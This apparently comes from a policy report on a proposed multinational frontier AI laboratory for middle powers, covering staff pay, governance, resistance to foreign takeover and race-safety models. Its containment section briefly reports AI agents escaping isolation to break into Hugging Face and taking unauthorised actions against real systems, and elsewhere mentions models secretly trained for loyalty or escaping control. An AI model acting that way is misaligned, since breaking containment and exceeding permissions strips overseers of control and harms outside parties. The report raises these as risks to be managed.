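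This ratio also makes it unwise to economise on pay. The plan assigns about $90 million of chips and buildings to each employee, while an engineer's pay over four years is roughly $13 million. If better staff made the machines 5% more productive, the gain would be worth $14–15 billion, more than the whole budget for senior researchers. 宁明亮Seerning makes a similar point about Chinese companies, whose recruiters justify huge salaries by the computing that one good researcher can save.

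Studies that Sanders and Schneier cite found that companies that let researchers publish can hire them for about 20% less than companies that forbid it. If that held for Leicht's 3,000 technical staff, letting them publish would save $8 billion over four years. It may not hold, because the researchers in those studies earned ordinary salaries, and 20% of $3 million is a lot to give up for a publication record. Publishing would also give the laboratory's results to every competitor, which would hurt it little at first, when it was behind, and more as it caught up.

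American immigration policy might send some people abroad. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors the government could target its employees' visas because of the company's views on AI policy. The administration has also proposed charging $103,265 for some applications for H-1B visas, the usual permit for skilled workers, and ending the 60-day period that workers have to find a new job before they must leave. In June, its export order cut Anthropic's foreign employees off from the company's best models. A country that promised fast visas and permanent residence could offer these workers security that no American employer can.

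But few people have such visas. The US government approved 219 H-1B workers for Anthropic between 2021 and 2026, though other foreign staff have different permits or green cards. Leicht puts more hope in citizens of middle powers who work in California and might come home for the right project. They probably outnumber the visa holders, since many will have become permanent residents or American citizens, which also makes them harder to persuade.

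### Recruiting in Paris and London with private money

Leicht thinks the best way to recruit is to hire a few respected leaders first, because researchers assess a project by its leaders' scientific judgement and their freedom to act on it. Two new European companies have tried this. Yann LeCun, a French winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, left Meta at the end of 2025 and co-founded AMI Labs in Paris. In March 2026 it raised about $1 billion at a valuation of about $3.5 billion. David Silver, who led Google DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London, which raised about $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of about $5 billion.

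AMI and Ineffable both show that a famous researcher can raise large sums and build a team outside the United States within months. Neither founder had to match Meta's offers for every hire. Their staff get shares that could multiply many times over, since a company worth $5 billion has far more room to grow than one worth $1.5 trillion. A state laboratory that paid only in cash could not offer such shares, and would be competing with both companies for the same people.

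They also offer a different kind of work. LeCun's company, AMI, wants to build models of the physical world, and Silver's wants AI that learns mainly from its own experience instead of from human text. A researcher who thinks the American companies are on the wrong track has a good reason to join either. Leicht regards AMI's approach as a long shot and wants the state laboratory to follow the method that already works. That would give the laboratory less to offer such researchers, because they would do much the same work as in San Francisco, several months behind.

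The two companies are also much smaller. A billion dollars would cover the pay of Leicht's 3,000 technical staff for about five weeks. AMI and Ineffable are good evidence that a state laboratory could attract its first 50 or 100 people if it found the right leader. They provide little evidence about whether it could attract the next 3,000, who would be joining an organisation with many managers and several governments behind it. AMI also has an office in New York, a sign that even a Paris company with a famous founder has to hire some people where they already live.

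### Would voters and universities accept it?

The average technical employee in Leicht's plan would earn about 14 times as much as the British prime minister. Voters have objected to much smaller sums. In 2012 Stephen Hester, chief executive of the Royal Bank of Scotland, gave up a bonus of nearly £1 million after a political outcry, even though ministers had reasonably defended it on the grounds that the bank, which was more than 80% state-owned, needed good managers to recover taxpayers' money. A laboratory that paid thousands of employees several million pounds each would face the same objections every year in every member country, and an opposition party could promise to end it.

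Supporters can reply that pay is only an eighth of the budget, that saving on it would waste the rest, and that most recruits would bring high incomes, and the tax on them, into the country. Britain already supports this kind of pay in a small way through research tax credits, of which OpenAI's London company received £4.7 million for 2025. These are good arguments for a treasury, but they are unlikely to persuade a nurse who has been refused a pay rise by that treasury. A government would probably do better to be open about the pay from the start and to limit the highest packages to the few people it can't do without.

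Universities have a different objection, which is that they are already losing researchers to companies. Sanders and Schneier cite a model, based on data from nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry within a year than ten-year veterans with average citations. They urge public institutions to offer intellectual freedom and fairer salaries instead of competing on pay. They point to Apertus as an example, an open language model that two Swiss universities built with the national supercomputing centre without trying to compete at the frontier.

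A state laboratory that paid $3.3 million a year could hire almost any computer scientist in the coalition, including the people who built Apertus. Leicht's plan avoids taking some of these researchers from universities by recruiting mainly from American companies, whose researchers have already left academia. If that recruitment fell short, managers with 3,000 posts to fill and a deadline would turn to the nearest universities and pay American salaries to people who had never trained a frontier model.

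Part of the staff budget could make up for this. One per cent of $65 billion, spread over four years, would pay more than 3,000 doctoral students a stipend of $50,000 a year. The laboratory could also let professors keep part-time university posts, as many technology companies do. But doctoral students need supervisors, and the researchers the laboratory most wanted to hire would often be the best able to teach them.

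## How could the laboratory stay free of political control?

A state laboratory would need several freedoms, including exemption from public pay limits. A government can protect most of them by writing them into law, funding the laboratory in advance and giving it its own board. Britain did much of this for a research agency called ARIA, and ministers appear to have kept to the arrangement so far. But ARIA is small, and few voters have heard of it. Ministers would find it much harder to leave a $500 billion laboratory alone, and would have better reasons to interfere.

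### Seven freedoms, and how laboratories lose them

| Freedom | How a laboratory usually loses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring and pay | The finance ministry has to approve each high salary, and candidates accept other offers while they wait |
| Buying equipment | The law requires open tenders, and losing bidders challenge the result in court |
| Choice of research | A minister makes the next grant conditional on a change of subject |
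| Location of sites | Every country that pays wants jobs and contracts at home |
| Publication | Officials ask to see results first, or the security services classify them |
| Money that outlasts a government | Parliament votes funds a year at a time, and a new government cuts its predecessor's projects |
| Permission to fail | Critics call every abandoned project a waste, so managers choose safe ones |

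Most of these losses are delays, and few require a minister to give a researcher an order. The machines in Leicht's plan would cost $43–51 billion a year to own and run, so leaving them idle for a month while officials considered an approval would waste about $4 billion. Freedom to publish matters less here than at a university, because a frontier laboratory would keep its best methods secret anyway. But its staff would still need to be able to report bad news, such as a disappointing test result.

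### ARIA: a law that limits ministers

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) pays universities and companies to do research that will probably fail but would matter a great deal if it worked. The British government committed £800 million to it and modelled it on ARPA, the American agency that funded the forerunner of the internet, according to the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, 2022).

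The UK's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* gives the minister few powers over the work of the agency, known as ARIA. The minister can give ARIA orders only in the interests of national security. The minister chose the first chief executive, but ARIA's chair appoints later ones, and the minister can refuse a candidate only on national-security grounds. Ministers cannot dissolve ARIA until February 2032, ten years after the Act passed, and even then both Houses of Parliament must agree. The Act also lets ARIA give particular weight to research with a high risk of failure, which helps its managers defend unsuccessful projects.

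Other exemptions save ARIA time. British procurement law excludes it, so it can buy equipment without a formal tender. Journalists can't use the Freedom of Information Act to get documents from it, though they can ask its parent department, DSIT, for whatever the department holds. DSIT and ARIA's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023) required Treasury approval for only one business case to cover the agency's whole first multi-year budget. It also lets ARIA pay 24 senior people above the Treasury's usual threshold for ten years without asking each time.

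In return, ARIA must publish the names of those it funds, except where national security forbids it, and a breakdown of its spending by region. The government's chief auditor checks its accounts and can investigate whether it gives value for money. Its leaders also answer to Parliament, where a committee chair asked them at one hearing how they would decide to stop a programme.

Officials expected ministers to be tempted to interfere with ARIA. Sarah Hodgetts, the civil servant in charge of the plans for the agency, said that ministers in all four UK governments had "signed in blood" to protect its independence, according to Research Professional News' *Officials are “trying to protect” new agency from themselves*. Wonkhe, a higher-education policy website, observes that ministers can share the credit for ARIA's work but can't tell it what to do.

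ARIA has since survived a change of government. Conservative ministers created it, and Labour ministers increased its funding in 2025, a year after taking office. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) shows spending of £152 million across 15 programmes in the year to March 2026, up from £31 million the year before. ARIA spent £32 million less than Parliament had allowed, partly because its managers can shrink or stop projects that disappoint. They redirected part of a programme on AI safety when the field moved faster than they expected, and doubled their investment in cheaper AI hardware. The auditors approved the accounts, but that is little evidence of the quality of the research.

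Four gaps in ARIA's protection would matter much more for a frontier laboratory:

- **Money.** The law guarantees ARIA's existence but not its income. Parliament sets a spending limit every year, the minister can attach conditions to grants, and ARIA loses any grant it has not drawn by the end of the year. A laboratory that had to order chips years ahead could not work this way.
- **The board.** The minister appoints the chair and nearly all the other non-executive members, who must be a majority, and can remove them on any grounds the minister considers appropriate. A hostile minister could replace the chair and wait for the new one to choose a different chief executive.
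- **Research choices.** The promise that ARIA and not ministers will choose its programmes is in the framework agreement, which has no legal force. Parliament could also repeal the whole Act before 2032.
- **National security.** This exception is narrow for an agency that funds work on batteries and mitochondria. But governments already treat frontier models as a security matter, so a minister could use the same power to block a release, forbid a partnership or steer the research of a frontier laboratory.

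### The Alan Turing Institute: independent in law, dependent for money

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI centre, is a charity, and ministers had no power to direct it as they could a government department. But in July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, got most of what he wanted from it by writing a letter. The BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* (2025) reports that Kyle told the institute to put defence and national security at the core of its work, suggested that it overhaul its leadership, and made further investment depend on "delivery of the vision" in the letter. The Stack reported that Kyle acknowledged the institute's independence but said it had to deliver value for money.

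The Alan Turing Institute agreed within weeks to "step up" its defence work. Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* (2025) reports that employees had earlier accused Kyle of threatening to withdraw its funding. In September, the chief executive, Jean Innes, announced that she would leave (Times Higher Education, *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down*, 2025). In October, the institute chose a former air commodore to review how it could support the government's defence aims (Claridge, *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme*, 2025). The new programme kept health and the environment alongside defence, so the institute did not give way on everything.

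The institute was already in trouble before the minister intervened. In late 2024, 93 employees signed a letter saying they had no confidence in its leaders, and a review by its public funder, UK Research and Innovation, found that its governance had to change. UnHerd (2025) blames the institute's own weak record for the intervention. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* links the minister's letter to the removal of 78 projects. But the institute's chief scientist had said in April, three months before the minister's letter, that only 22 of its 104 projects would continue, which would have ended 82. The minister's letter therefore probably changed the institute's research focus and leadership much more than the number of projects.

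Later reviews support both sides. In April 2026 the funder found that the Alan Turing Institute's strategy and value for money were still not good enough, according to JawaPos' *Institut AI Unggulan Inggris Didesak Reformasi Strategis Usai Dinilai Kurang Efektif* (2026). That review followed a whistleblower's complaint to the charity regulator. The institute's new chief executive, George Williamson, previously worked on national security in government. By the end of November, a review had found the institute on the right trajectory, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026).

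The institute had little protection because it depended on a five-year grant of £100 million from one public funder. A board of trustees can't refuse a demand for long if refusing means closing. The institute's poor record also left it with few defenders. A frontier laboratory would be similarly exposed in its early years, when it had spent a great deal and had no good model yet. Ministers would probably ask it for defence work first.

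### Airbus: forty years from partnership to normal company

Airbus began in 1970 as a partnership between a French and a German manufacturer, and Spanish and British companies later joined. The partners owned the factories, divided the work on each aircraft among themselves and sold the parts to the partnership. Each partner could therefore gain by overcharging the organisation it partly owned. Governments lent money to develop new aircraft and took a close interest in who built what. The British government had pulled out of the project in 1969, but a British company carried on making the wings, and Britain rejoined in 1979.

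Airbus's French, German and Spanish partners merged into EADS in 2000, and in 2001 Airbus became a single company with its own factories. National politics continued inside the group, which had two chief executives, one French and one German. In 2006 workers in Toulouse found that wiring from Hamburg did not fit the A380, the company's largest aircraft, partly because the sites used different versions of the same design software. EADS expected the resulting delays to cut its profits by €4.8 billion over five years. In 2012 the German government's opposition ended EADS's planned merger with the British defence company BAE Systems.

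The failed merger led to new rules at Airbus in 2013. Governments gave up any right to appoint directors to the main board or veto business decisions. France and Germany now hold just under 11% of the shares each, and Spain about 4%. The most sensitive military work sits in separate subsidiaries, where the French and German governments have a say over some directors. When Airbus announced 15,000 job cuts in 2020, the French finance ministry called the number excessive but could not veto them.

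Politically divided owners built Airbus into a company that has outsold Boeing, but it first delivered more airliners than Boeing only in 2003, 33 years after its founding. Its governments gave up control only once sales covered its costs. Airbus could survive a two-year delay because an aircraft design sells for decades, whereas Leicht expects a frontier model to stay useful for about three months. However, Leicht's plan copies only the public ownership of Airbus. The laboratory would be run as a single company from the start, which avoids the worst feature of the original Airbus.

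### The European Space Agency: contracts follow contributions

The European Space Agency (ESA) tries to give each member country's companies contracts in proportion to what that country pays. It measures this with a return coefficient:

**return coefficient = country's share of contracts ÷ country's share of contributions**

If a country pays 20% of the European Space Agency's budget and its companies win 18% of the work, its return coefficient is 0.9. ESA's founding convention treats 1 as the ideal and does not allow the minimum to be set below 0.8. It also gives more weight to technically advanced work, so that no country gets only the simple jobs.

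The rule helps raise money, because a minister can tell voters that the contribution will create jobs at home. In November 2025 the members promised a record €22.1 billion, mostly for the next three years. Those promises also outlast many of the governments that make them, while ARIA has no such assurance about its funding.

The rule also determines who builds what before anyone compares bids. Companies in 13 countries make the Ariane 6 rocket, which first flew in July 2024, four years late. The pandemic and technical problems caused part of that delay, so we can't say how much the rule contributed. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, recommended phasing out the rule in a 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness.

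A similar rule at a frontier laboratory would do the most harm to its data centres. Suppose all 27 EU countries, Canada and Australia joined, and each wanted an equal share of the three million chips in Leicht's plan. Each would get about 100,000, while a single one-gigawatt site could hold more than 500,000. The researchers would have 29 medium-sized sites, none big enough for their largest training runs. Leicht already expects to add some host countries for political reasons and to spread offices over several cities, partly so that researchers can live where they like. Spreading out offices is reasonable, but spreading out the largest data centres is much riskier.

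ESA's director general, Josef Aschbacher, has proposed that for some programmes, companies compete for the work first and their governments then pay in proportion to what they win. The laboratory could do the same. Its managers would choose sites based on power supply and speed of construction, and the host countries would pay more because they got the jobs and tax revenue. Countries without a site could receive shares in the laboratory and guaranteed access to its models in return for their funding.

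### Two designs: ARIA's freedoms, or a company with "czars"

The Tony Blair Institute recommended ARIA's legislation and funding as the template for Sentinel, the British laboratory it proposed in 2023. It expected an ordinary public laboratory to fail. It wanted a technical expert in charge, preferably someone who had run a leading company's laboratory, with the freedom to hire top people and make deals with companies quickly. It said the government should pass new laws if that required them.

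Modelling Sentinel on ARIA was sensible, but ARIA had been operating for only a few months and had no record to judge. The plan would also have copied ARIA's weaknesses, above all its dependence on yearly grants. In addition, Sentinel was supposed both to do AI research and to grow into the "brain" of an international regulator. A laboratory that built frontier models and also wrote the rules for them would be regulating itself.

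Leicht goes further and proposes something close to a private company. Its founders would choose the research and run it much as the American laboratories are run. Each participating country would appoint a "project czar", a politician or official of ministerial or similar rank, with a team of capable policy staff. The czars would handle all communication between the laboratory and the governments. They would warn the laboratory when it was about to do something a government could not accept, and warn governments when they were obstructing the laboratory. Leicht wants the czars and their staff kept completely separate from the technical work.

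The czars could absorb a lot of political pressure that would otherwise reach the researchers. A minister with a complaint would have one person to call, who would understand the project. But Leicht leaves open who decides when a czar and the founders disagree. If all 29 countries appointed czars, and each objected to one decision in 20, independently of the others, about 77% of decisions would meet at least one objection. Individual czars therefore can't have vetoes over ordinary decisions. They are also political appointees, so many would leave when their governments fell. If the average government lasted three years, the laboratory would have to win over a new czar about ten times a year.

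One solution is to let the founders decide everything except a few questions listed in the founding agreement, such as selling the company or allowing a new military use, which would go to a vote of governments. The vote should require a large majority but not unanimity, because a unanimity rule would let Washington block a decision by winning over a single government.

### The case for political control

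Protecting a laboratory from ministers can also protect it from deserved criticism. The people who pay for it have a right to know what it does with the money. A private company that wastes billions loses its investors, but a state laboratory with guaranteed funding and few customers could go on failing for years, and its leaders would have an incentive to report steady progress. At the Turing Institute, outsiders and unhappy staff exposed the problems, and the trustees might not have fixed them without pressure.

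A powerful model strengthens the case for oversight. Anthropic could turn down the Pentagon in February because the government did not own it, but a state laboratory's owner would also be its main customer. A government that wanted to read its opponents' messages or flood an election with persuasive propaganda could cite national security and ask for a version of the model without the usual safeguards. Independence protects the public in this case because staff who can safely refuse an order make misuse harder.

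But the laboratory's own leaders could also misuse its model. A few people would control the model's weights and training. They could use its hacking skills for themselves, leak it to a favoured company or party, or train it to serve their interests in ways that users could not easily detect. As coding agents do more of the work, fewer employees would have to take part, so fewer could object. A laboratory that no minister could inspect would be especially vulnerable. ARIA's exemption from freedom of information law is tolerable because ARIA mainly hands out research grants, but the same exemption would be much harder to defend for an organisation with a model that can break into banks.

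The laboratory needs protection from ministers in some matters and strict supervision in others. Politicians have little to contribute to the choice of a training method, but they have a legitimate interest in how much the laboratory spends, who may use its models and for what, and who can copy the weights. No government or executive should settle those questions alone.

### Which controls cost little time?

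Controls that apply rules set in advance, or check work afterwards, cost much less time than controls that make the laboratory ask permission.

| Control | What it guards against | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly outside audit | Fraud and hidden losses | Very little |
| Published limits on use | Misuse by governments | None for research, some for military and police use |
| Fixed charter | Ministers changing the purpose | None, until the charter needs changing |
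| Independent evaluators | Dangerous models and false claims of progress | Little if they work during training, up to a month if everyone waits for them |
| Approval of each large purchase or salary | Waste | Weeks or months each time |

Audit has worked well at ARIA, which increased its spending fivefold in a year while government auditors examined its accounts. Auditors mostly look at money that managers have already spent, so nobody has to wait for them. They can still make managers too cautious if they treat every failed experiment as waste. A clause like ARIA's, which accepts a high risk of failure, would help prevent this. Auditors should ask whether managers stopped bad projects promptly, not how many projects failed.

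**Published limits on use** would apply to the finished model, so they would hardly affect research. The member states could agree, for example, that no government may use the model to influence an election or to monitor its citizens without a court order, and that the laboratory must publish a list of its government customers. Security services would want some entries kept secret, but a committee drawn from several parliaments could see those. The limits would slow some legitimate military uses, and a government at war might ignore them. But a coalition has an advantage over a single state, because the other members could object, and the laboratory could refuse one government's request without defying all its owners.

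**A fixed charter** would prevent a letter like Kyle's from changing the laboratory's purpose, provided its funding did not depend on the same minister. The charter should set the laboratory's aims and forbidden uses, but not its methods. ARIA had to change its plans for AI within a few years, and a charter that committed a laboratory to one kind of model would go out of date even faster. Members could amend the charter by a two-thirds vote, with a full review every five years.

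Independent evaluation is the hardest safeguard to fit in without delay. If a model stays at the frontier for three months, holding it back for a 30-day evaluation uses up a third of that time. But evaluators can start on early versions while training continues, as the British AI Security Institute has done with American models before their release. The laboratory could also use the new model internally, under supervision, during the evaluation. The findings should go to the laboratory and the member governments at the same time, so that neither could suppress a bad result. Someone other than the laboratory must pay the evaluators. Giving them the power to block a release would be worth the delay only for severe dangers that the charter had defined beforehand.

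Governments are most used to controlling spending by approving purchases one at a time, but that control would do the most damage here. Leicht's laboratory would employ more than 3,000 people on salaries far above public limits, so even ARIA's 24 exemptions from such limits would run out in the first week of hiring. Parliaments could instead approve a total budget and a pay scale at the start and check the results each year, though they would probably catch some waste later than they would like.

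The laboratory's funding also needs protection from political control. If members paid several years' funding into the company at the start, a new minister could not threaten to stop next year's grant. The members could release the rest once the evaluators, rather than ministers, had confirmed that the laboratory had met targets the members agreed beforehand. The laboratory would still be accountable for failure, but much less exposed to shifts in political support.

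### Keeping the laboratory from a foreign buyer

A laboratory free of control by its own government could still come under foreign control, as DeepMind did when Google bought it. The danger would be greatest if the project partly succeeded, because it would then have valuable staff and technology but too little money to continue, and an American company could offer to buy it. Leicht also expects the US government to take stakes in American laboratories, so it might own part of the buyer.

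Several ownership rules would make a takeover harder:

- **A public majority.** The member states could keep more than half the votes even after selling shares to private investors. This is the simplest protection, but it also leaves governments with the most power over the company.
- **A cap on other shareholders.** Airbus does not let any ordinary shareholder hold more than 15% of its shares. The cap stops a hostile buyer from gaining control without giving ministers any say in daily business.
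- **A special share.** The British government holds one in BAE Systems, which prevents the company from dropping its limit on foreign shareholdings without the government's consent.
- **A screening law.** Britain's National Security and Investment Act of 2021, passed seven years after the DeepMind sale, lets ministers block the purchase of companies in sensitive fields, including AI.

The EU's top court has struck down several special shares that gave governments wide discretion over investors, because they restricted the free movement of capital. In 2002 it accepted a Belgian one that let ministers oppose only certain decisions about energy infrastructure, within strict time limits and subject to court review. A special share in the laboratory would therefore be legally safer if it covered only a few named events, such as a change of control or the transfer of weights abroad. This would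 also suit the researchers, since a minister could not use the share to interfere with anything else.

These rules protect the shares, but a buyer may be able to get the laboratory's staff and technology without them. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an American AI start-up, and paid about $650 million, mostly to license its technology, without buying the company. To prevent a similar deal, the charter would have to require the members' consent before anyone licensed the weights or the training methods to an outsider. It could also give the member states a permanent copy of every model and the right to match any offer for the company. The staff could still leave, and the best of them probably would if the laboratory ran short of money or chips.

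## Would one more frontier laboratory make AI safer or more dangerous?

Even a well-run state laboratory could make AI more dangerous by pushing its rivals to hurry. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht writes that many people who work on AI safety have hesitated to support a European frontier model for this reason, but considers it a bad reason. In the best-known model of an AI race, a laboratory that catches up with the leaders can cause them to take fewer precautions, but one that stays well behind hardly affects them.

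### How a race makes teams careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

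Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its hostility to the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its precautions slightly is slightly more likely to win, and the more hostile it is, the more it values that. But it also runs a higher risk of disaster if it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n when there are n teams. The two effects balance at

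**s = µ ÷ (e × n)**

or at complete safety if the result is above 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them or when they are more hostile. They take more when capability matters more than risk-taking, which is what a high µ means.

The table gives the chance of disaster calculated from the paper's formulas, with e = 0.5 and µ = 1. When µ = 1, the best possible team taking every precaution would only tie with the worst possible team taking none.

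| What the teams know | 2 teams | 3 teams | 4 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 50% |
| Only their own | 56% | 63% | 68% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% | 61% |

The inputs are invented, so only the direction of the changes is meaningful. An extra team increases the danger in every row. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams neglect safety, and adding teams makes a weak winner less likely. They also found that teams are most careful when they know least about their own and their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or sees a rival close behind, has a reason to take more risk.

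### Would the leaders notice a latecomer?

Those figures assume that a fourth team is as likely as any other to be the best. A state laboratory founded in 2027 would not be. The leaders also know roughly how good their rivals are from published tests, so the last row of the table is the closest to reality. In that case, the leader's precautions depend only on its lead over the second team:

**leader's safety = lead ÷ e**, up to a maximum of 1

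The second team could win by dropping its precautions, but it would then risk a disaster. The leader can take precautions up to the point where the second team would rather accept that risk than let the leader win. A fourth team that everyone knows is far behind does not change the lead, so the risk stays at 53% instead of rising to 61%.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9, the second team has 0.6, and e is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. A new laboratory with a capability of 0.5 changes nothing. One with a capability of 0.8 cuts the lead to 0.1, which lowers the leader's safety level to 0.2 and doubles the chance of disaster to 80%. The new laboratory therefore makes the race more dangerous only if it overtakes the second team, as its supporters hope it will.

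For its first few years, a state laboratory would probably be more like the newcomer with 0.5, since even Mistral is far behind the three leading American companies. Brookings doubts that scattered national projects costing a few billion would change the strategic balance. But a $500 billion coalition might provoke a reaction before it had a model. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers a similar possibility, that China would speed up if the United States merged its AI projects into one.

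Hostility also matters, but only the second team's. If the newcomer with an ability of 0.8 had a hostility, e, of only 0.1, it would rather let the American leader win than gamble, and the leader could return to a safety level of 0.6. A laboratory owned by close American allies would therefore be a less dangerous competitor than a Chinese one with the same ability. But the governments that would mind an American victory most also have the strongest motive to build a laboratory.

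In later models, too, the danger comes when the gap between rivals closes. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that states compete less when they discover they are far apart, and drastically reduce safety when they discover they are close. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a state that is behind waits until it catches up before using a risky technology, as long as it is not very capable or the rivalry is only moderate. It may not wait if the rivalry is fierce and it is fairly capable.

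In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner can cause a disaster. This probably makes a laggard look safer than it is, because a third-best AI could still help hackers or escape its developers' control. Falling behind may also make people reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe over safe development. Participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. The result is weak evidence about laboratories, because players in a simple game don't have regulators or a reputation to protect, but a state laboratory would also start from behind and its staff would know it.

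A new laboratory could also complicate an agreement to slow down. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two firms that each profit from having better technology than the other, although more advanced technology raises the risk of a disaster that hits both. Each firm would stop if it were sure the other would. They race until the disaster comes if each thinks the other is probably too irrational to stop, but some coordination is guaranteed if they trust each other enough. Every extra laboratory near the frontier is one more that the others have to trust. If each laboratory independently had a 90% chance of keeping its promise to slow down, the chance that all of them would keep it would be 73% with three laboratories and 66% with four.

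### Protecting the weights and containing the agents

A frontier laboratory is a target for spies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) uses a five-level security scale from the American research institute RAND. In 2024 no AI company had reached level three, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A company needs level four or five to keep out a determined state.

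Reaching those levels would change daily life in the laboratory. Belfield points to government sites where staff work in windowless rooms without their own phones or ordinary office software. They may need the right citizenship, and must accept checks on their finances and foreign travel. Belfield expects such rules to slow research and put off recruits. They would be especially awkward for a multinational laboratory that hoped to hire foreign researchers from California. Hiring only citizens is also a poor safeguard. Although Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most damaging spy in the American atomic bomb project, was a German refugee with British citizenship, several of the other spies were American.

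A laboratory's model weights are worth stealing only if they are better than those a thief can download. A laboratory that trailed the best open-weight models would lose little from a theft, though the danger would grow as it caught up. But if it ran American coding agents on its own chips, as Leicht suggests, it would hold some of the most valuable weights in the world from the start. Forethought notes that some security weaknesses increase with the number of projects and others with the number of people and buildings. Leicht's plan would add data centres in several countries and more than 3,000 people.

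The laboratory would also have to contain its own agents. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, according to the independent evaluator METR. In the same month, Schwab and colleagues report, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed 19 cases, in ten test runs, of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people. The institute and OpenAI had much more experience testing such agents than a new laboratory would. Recruits from the American companies would bring some of that experience with them. But Leicht's budget has no separate item for security or containment, so that work would compete with research for staff and computing.

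Public funding could push the laboratory to rush. Leicht expects the project to face scrutiny from fickle electorates. To most voters, a model held back for safety reasons would look much like one that doesn't work. If governments released money only when the laboratory reached a certain score, its managers would have a strong reason to test less. The independent evaluators discussed earlier would help, provided the targets included safety as well as capability.

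### How another laboratory could make AI safer

The best safety argument for another laboratory is that it would spread power more widely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could turn a world of independent states into a hierarchy. Forethought tentatively argues that the West should not merge its AI projects into one, because independent projects limit each other's power. Rivals have the expertise to expose malpractice, such as a model secretly trained to be loyal to a few people. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best systems instead of keeping them to themselves.

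Three American companies already compete at the frontier. Washington has power over all three and restricted two of them in June. A European laboratory would be less subject to that power than a fourth American company, but it would have to be good enough to offer a real alternative. It would also be a new concentration of power, which its own governments would have to keep in check.

A state laboratory might also face less pressure to release models early. Belfield argues that competitors, shareholders and limited cash push companies to move quickly, while most of the harm from an accident would fall on other people. A laboratory with several years of guaranteed funding could afford to wait. That advantage might not last, because the laboratory would need large annual subsidies and treasuries would soon want it to find customers.

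Some supporters want to make caution a selling point. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue that valuable industries won't use AI widely until they can control it and rely on it. They think countries with strong courts and data protection are well placed to meet that need. But American companies want the same customers, and Forethought points out that competition improves safety only if buyers can tell which systems are safer.

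Anthropic is the closest existing test of whether a safety-minded newcomer improves the field. Its founders left OpenAI partly over safety concerns, and in February the company defied the Pentagon. It now has the top-ranked model, so a careful newcomer can succeed. But its rivals now also have another strong competitor to keep up with, and nobody knows how fast they would have moved without it.

Building models could also make governments better regulators. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues that shaping global rules requires the ability to develop and evaluate frontier systems independently. People who have trained a large model know where a developer could hide a problem. But a government can get much of this knowledge by hiring people who have done the work elsewhere, as the AI Security Institute has. Regulators are also held back more by weak legal powers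 than by lack of knowledge. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in the 20 jurisdictions they studied has the power to act on its findings. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally requires developers to have their models evaluated.

### A bargaining chip for a joint project

In the race model, merging teams reduces the danger in most situations. A laboratory that middle powers built without the United States would add a team, while a joint project that absorbed the American laboratories would remove several. Threatening to build the laboratory could therefore improve safety if it persuaded the United States to agree to a joint project.

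Belfield proposes a US-led partnership of allies and leading companies. It would start with one pilot model and build bigger machines if that went well. Later it would absorb the remaining private and national projects, and chipmakers would give it priority over other buyers. In Belfield's judgement, it ranks ahead of purely private and purely national projects on safety, legitimacy, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, but last on feasibility. Belfield reasons that several governments would see the evidence before each big decision, so no single leader could easily skip a test. China would also have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because American officials would find it hard to persuade every ally to join one in secret.

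If the United States preferred to build frontier AI alone, its allies could threaten to build a rival laboratory. They have Dutch chipmaking machines, East Asian chip factories, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity in Canada, France and Scandinavia. Withholding these would slow an American project relative to China's, which would give the United States a reason to include its allies. The threat could work even if nobody expected the rival laboratory to win.

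Belfield admits that the East Asian allies' need for American protection weakens the threat, and doubts that Britain or France would replace that protection. Membership might not bring much control either, because Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions and consult the others. During the Second World War, Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the American atomic bomb project, and afterwards Washington refused to share the bomb with them.

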